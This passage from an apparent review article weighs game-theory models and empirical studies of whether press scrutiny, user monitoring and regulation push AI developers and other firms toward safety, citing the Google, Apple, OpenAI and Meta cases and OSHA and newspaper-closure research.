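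This limit is serious because the mechanism relies on users' self-interest. Suppose a product is worth 4 to its user whether or not it is safe, and all the harm falls on strangers. An accurate report then gives a selfish user no reason to refuse it. The developer keeps every sale, and safety work would only lower its payoff by 0.5. Some customers boycott companies on principle, but neither paper models them. Many of the most serious worries about AI, such as its use in cyberattacks, involve harm to people who never chose the product.

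The outlets in the second paper make mistakes but have no bias. Real commentators are often too enthusiastic or too critical about AI, and Correia da Fonseca and colleagues note that bias may be profitable. They propose a future model in which an outlet begins by trusting or distrusting all developers and changes its mind about a developer only if its investigation uncovers the truth.

The payoffs suggest that such a bias would hurt readers more than it would weaken the pressure on developers. If investigations uncover the truth 80% of the time, a trusting outlet recommends every safe product and 20% of unsafe ones, while a distrusting outlet recommends 80% of safe products and no unsafe ones. In both cases a safe product is 80 percentage points more likely to be recommended than an unsafe one, which gives developers the same incentive as an unbiased outlet with 90% accuracy. But compared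 with readers of that unbiased outlet, readers of the trusting outlet adopt more unsafe products, and readers of the distrusting one miss more safe ones. The main danger to the mechanism is a bias that stops an outlet from investigating.

Users in the model also follow at most one outlet, whereas real readers see many, which may contradict each other. Following several can help. If three outlets are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time, above the 75% needed when safety costs half of a developer's income from a sale. Three outlets that copy each other's stories also copy the mistakes, so together they are no more accurate than one.

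The second paper leaves out legal enforcement to isolate the effect of reputation. It states that enforcement, mainly by governments, "is needed to ensure safety under all circumstances". This is more modest than the abstract, which calls media a "powerful soft regulator".

Balabanova and colleagues did not fit either model to data. They did not measure what safety costs a developer, how many customers leave after a bad report or what an investigation costs. They argue that AI develops too quickly to wait for good data on regulation.

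### When users have to check for themselves

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, March 2026) looks at users who deal with the same developer repeatedly. Balabanova is one of its six equal first authors. The paper defines trust as checking less often. For example, a user who trusts a chatbot no longer verifies its answers or looks up its audit results.

In the paper's simulations, a user and a developer meet for ten rounds. The developer is either safe or unsafe throughout, and the user has five options:

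- always adopt, without checking;
- never adopt;
- adopt at first, check every round, and continue only if the developer was safe in the previous one;
- do the same, but after three safe rounds in a row, keep adopting and check only a quarter of the time;
- do the same, but after three unsafe rounds in a row, stop adopting and check only a quarter of the time.

The user gains 4 per round from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The developer gains 4 per round from a user who adopts, and gives up 0.5 to make the product safe. An unsafe developer also incurs a penalty each round the user adopts. The penalty represents formal regulation, but none of the players is a regulator, so the model leaves out the possibility that a regulator neglects enforcement.

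A safe developer earns 3.5 per round from any user who adopts. With a penalty of 0.1, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks but averages only 0.39 from a user who does, because that user leaves after the first round. If all users are willing to adopt, safe development is therefore more profitable once about 11% of them check. Without any penalty the threshold is 14%, and with a penalty above 0.5 safe development is more profitable even if nobody checks.

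Because monitoring has a cost, each user would do better leaving it to others. Once developers are safe, a user who never checks avoids that cost entirely. Even a user who relaxes after three good rounds still bears nearly half of it.

Bashir and colleagues ran their calculations for very large populations with a penalty of 0.1, well below the cost of safety. When the monitoring cost was low, developers became safe and users adopted their products. At a monitoring cost of 0.5, the share of safe developers rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, most users first adopted AI without monitoring developers, developers took advantage by dropping safety, and users then stopped adopting AI.

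The good outcome at a low monitoring cost may be temporary, because blind adopters still earn slightly more than users who check. The paper's stability analysis supports this, because a market of safe developers and blind adopters is stable only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

Safe development persisted at higher monitoring costs when agents learned by trial and error instead of copying each other. Agents who occasionally experiment continue to do some checking even when it brings no net benefit. When they experimented 10% of the time, 56% of developers were still safe at a monitoring cost of 2.

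Bashir and colleagues conclude that neither regulation alone nor blind trust is sufficient. Their claim about regulation goes somewhat beyond their results, since a large enough penalty keeps developers building safe AI even if nobody checks. But regulation alone can still fail in their model if unsafe AI harms its users. A very large population that has stopped adopting AI then stays that way however high the penalty is, because developers without customers never pay it.

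The paper has no media among its players, so it does not test media scrutiny directly, but it does expose a weakness in the claim that media can replace a regulator. The first media paper found a stable state with safe developers and idle regulators, but its users could only follow the commentators or refuse AI. If users could also adopt AI blindly, they would earn the same payoff of 4 as followers while developers were safe. Blind adoption could then spread by chance until fewer than one user in eight followed the commentators. Unsafe developers would then earn more than safe ones, as they do at times in the second media paper's cycles. A penalty larger than the cost of safety would protect users when few of them follow the commentators.

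### Why companies changed course

In the media models, a negative report affects a developer only through lost users. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention three cases in which companies changed something after bad publicity, but they give no figures on lost users. The missing figures do not rule out this mechanism, since a company may act early to avoid losing users.

Google's AI search answer about putting glue in pizza sauce fits the models best, because the fault was in the product itself. In a blog post at the end of May 2024, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, described more than a dozen technical improvements, including limits on the use of satire and forum posts. But she also wrote that people were more satisfied with search results when they got AI answers. Google's search revenue was about 14% higher that quarter than a year earlier, so any loss of users was too small to show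 in revenue.

The Apple case is less clear. In July 2019, the *Guardian* reported that contractors were listening to confidential recordings from Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Apple suspended the practice about a week later, then apologised and made the reviews opt-in. Customers would probably care about this, but few would replace an iPhone because of it. Hamburg's data protection authority had also just opened proceedings against Google over a similar practice and urged other authorities to look at Apple. Lost sales and regulatory trouble were both possible motives, and the public record is not enough to tell them apart.

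At OpenAI, the pressure most likely came from staff. In May 2024, Vox revealed that departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a ban on criticizing the company. The ban did not make ChatGPT any worse for its users, and their number doubled between November 2023 and August 2024. But OpenAI competes for researchers, who had good reason to care about such terms. Within days of the report, chief executive Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, and the company told former employees it would release them from the clauses.

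In a later case, Reuters reported in August 2025 that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, before the story was published. A US senator announced an investigation the next day, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies later that month. At the end of August, Meta announced further restrictions on its chatbots' conversations with teenagers. This sequence suggests that Meta was responding more to officials than to users, although fear of losing parents' trust may have contributed.

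So publicity can change what AI companies do, but lost customers are the most plausible explanation only in Google's case. When officials apply the pressure, the media are helping formal regulation, and the same story might achieve little in a country whose officials have no power over the company. Pressure from staff doesn't require a regulator, but neither media paper models it. These cases were chosen because something changed, so they can't show how often companies ignore bad press.

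### Publicity about workplace safety

Larger studies of other industries avoid some of these problems. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, examined press releases from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). From 2009, OSHA's regional offices sent a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever a workplace inspection led to penalties above $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region.

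The cutoff created something close to an experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but in most regions only the first would get a press release. Johnson could therefore compare what happened at other workplaces near each. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so companies had little chance to keep their fines just below it.

In Johnson's 2017 draft, a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, a drop of 73%. Serious accidents also became less common. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) cites research in which a typical inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. Johnson's draft estimated that OSHA would need at least 40 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release, and the published paper raised the estimate to 210. The figure depends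 heavily on the method, but both estimates are large.

The improvement came from companies that the press releases did not name. The media models leave out this kind of deterrence, because in them a report affects only the sale of the product it covers. They may therefore underestimate the effect of the press.

However, the pressure in Johnson's study seems to have come from workers rather than customers. Workplaces improved substantially in areas with strong unions and not at all where unions were weak. Johnson argues that publicity helps workers demand safer conditions, but only if they have some bargaining power. A press release could also make managers expect more inspections. The difference between areas with strong and weak unions makes it less likely that this is the whole explanation, but doesn't rule it out, because workers can trigger an inspection by filing a complaint.

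Johnson (2022) supports the idea of media as a complement to a regulator, but it does not show what newspapers could have done without OSHA. OSHA had already investigated the company, documented the violations and imposed the fine, so a newspaper could report them at very little cost. Press coverage increased the effect of OSHA's enforcement, and the effects were larger in areas with robust local newspapers.

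### What happens when a newspaper closes

In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) studied the loss of local press scrutiny, using data on 26,450 violations between 2000 and 2017 at 10,647 facilities belonging to 1,383 US companies. The violations ranged from pollution to fraud, and 44 agencies had imposed penalties for them.

Heese and colleagues compared changes at facilities after a local newspaper closed with changes at facilities in places without a closure, to account for what would have happened anyway. In the three years after a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The small rise in violations suggests that most companies did not start breaking the law. The larger rise in penalties fits with more serious misconduct.

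A failing local economy could cause both newspaper closures and corporate misconduct. Heese and colleagues tested this explanation. The rise in misconduct after closures was concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper, and among large or heavily covered companies, which the press would otherwise have watched most closely. Misconduct also rose when newspapers closed because Craigslist, a classified advertising website, had expanded into their area and taken their advertising income.

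The data include only violations that an agency detected and penalised. If a newspaper's closure also deprives agencies of tips, the real increase in misconduct is larger than the measured increase. Heese and colleagues also found that factories released more toxic substances after a newspaper closed, a result that does not depend on penalties.

Here too the press worked alongside regulators. The agencies kept imposing penalties after the newspapers closed, but the penalties deterred companies less without local coverage. In remarks reproduced by Talking Biz News, a business journalism site, Heese said that without local coverage "you can pay the penalty to regulators without it affecting your reputation". This fits the media papers' idea that reputation matters to companies, but not the stronger claim that reputation can replace fines.

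Earlier research on the press gave mixed results. Heese and colleagues cite a study in which Russian companies improved their governance after critical coverage in the British and American press. The coverage also put pressure on Russian regulators. In another study they cite, US companies did not change executive pay in response to coverage. They also cite evidence that local newspapers write too favourably about companies that advertise with them, a bias that the media models leave out.

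### Readers, trust and disclosure

Media scrutiny can work through customers only if enough people hear the reports and believe them. In the second media paper, even an outlet that is never wrong needs 25% of users as readers if safety costs a developer a quarter of its income from a sale. According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 17% of people across 20 countries pay for online news. If only paying readers counted, that share would be below the 25% needed in the model.

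That comparison is too harsh, because free outlets and social media repeat big stories, so people can learn what a newspaper has found without paying for it. But this only solves the problem for developers. An outlet that pays for an investigation has more trouble recovering the cost if readers can get the results for free.

Trust in news is also low. Across 48 markets, 37% of people trust most news most of the time, the lowest share since the Reuters Institute began measuring this in 2015. In the United States, the share is 25%. In the first media paper, one in eight commentators would have to investigate for safety to be worthwhile. If only people who trust most news followed commentators' advice, that would rise to about a third, or half at the US figure. This comparison is rough, since people may believe a particular report without trusting news in general. Trust in the most widely used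 news brands has also held up better than trust in news overall, and well-known newspapers are more likely to be able to afford an investigation.

New disclosure laws might make such investigations cheaper. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report incidents, according to a November 2026 report in The Paypers, a trade news site.

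These duties could plausibly lower the cost of investigating, since the Apple, OpenAI and Meta stories all depended on insiders or internal documents, but this is an inference that neither media paper tests. A reporter can compare what a company does with what it promised in its published framework, and legal protection may make employees more willing to talk. The incident reports will help less, because companies send them to state officials, who may not make the details public.
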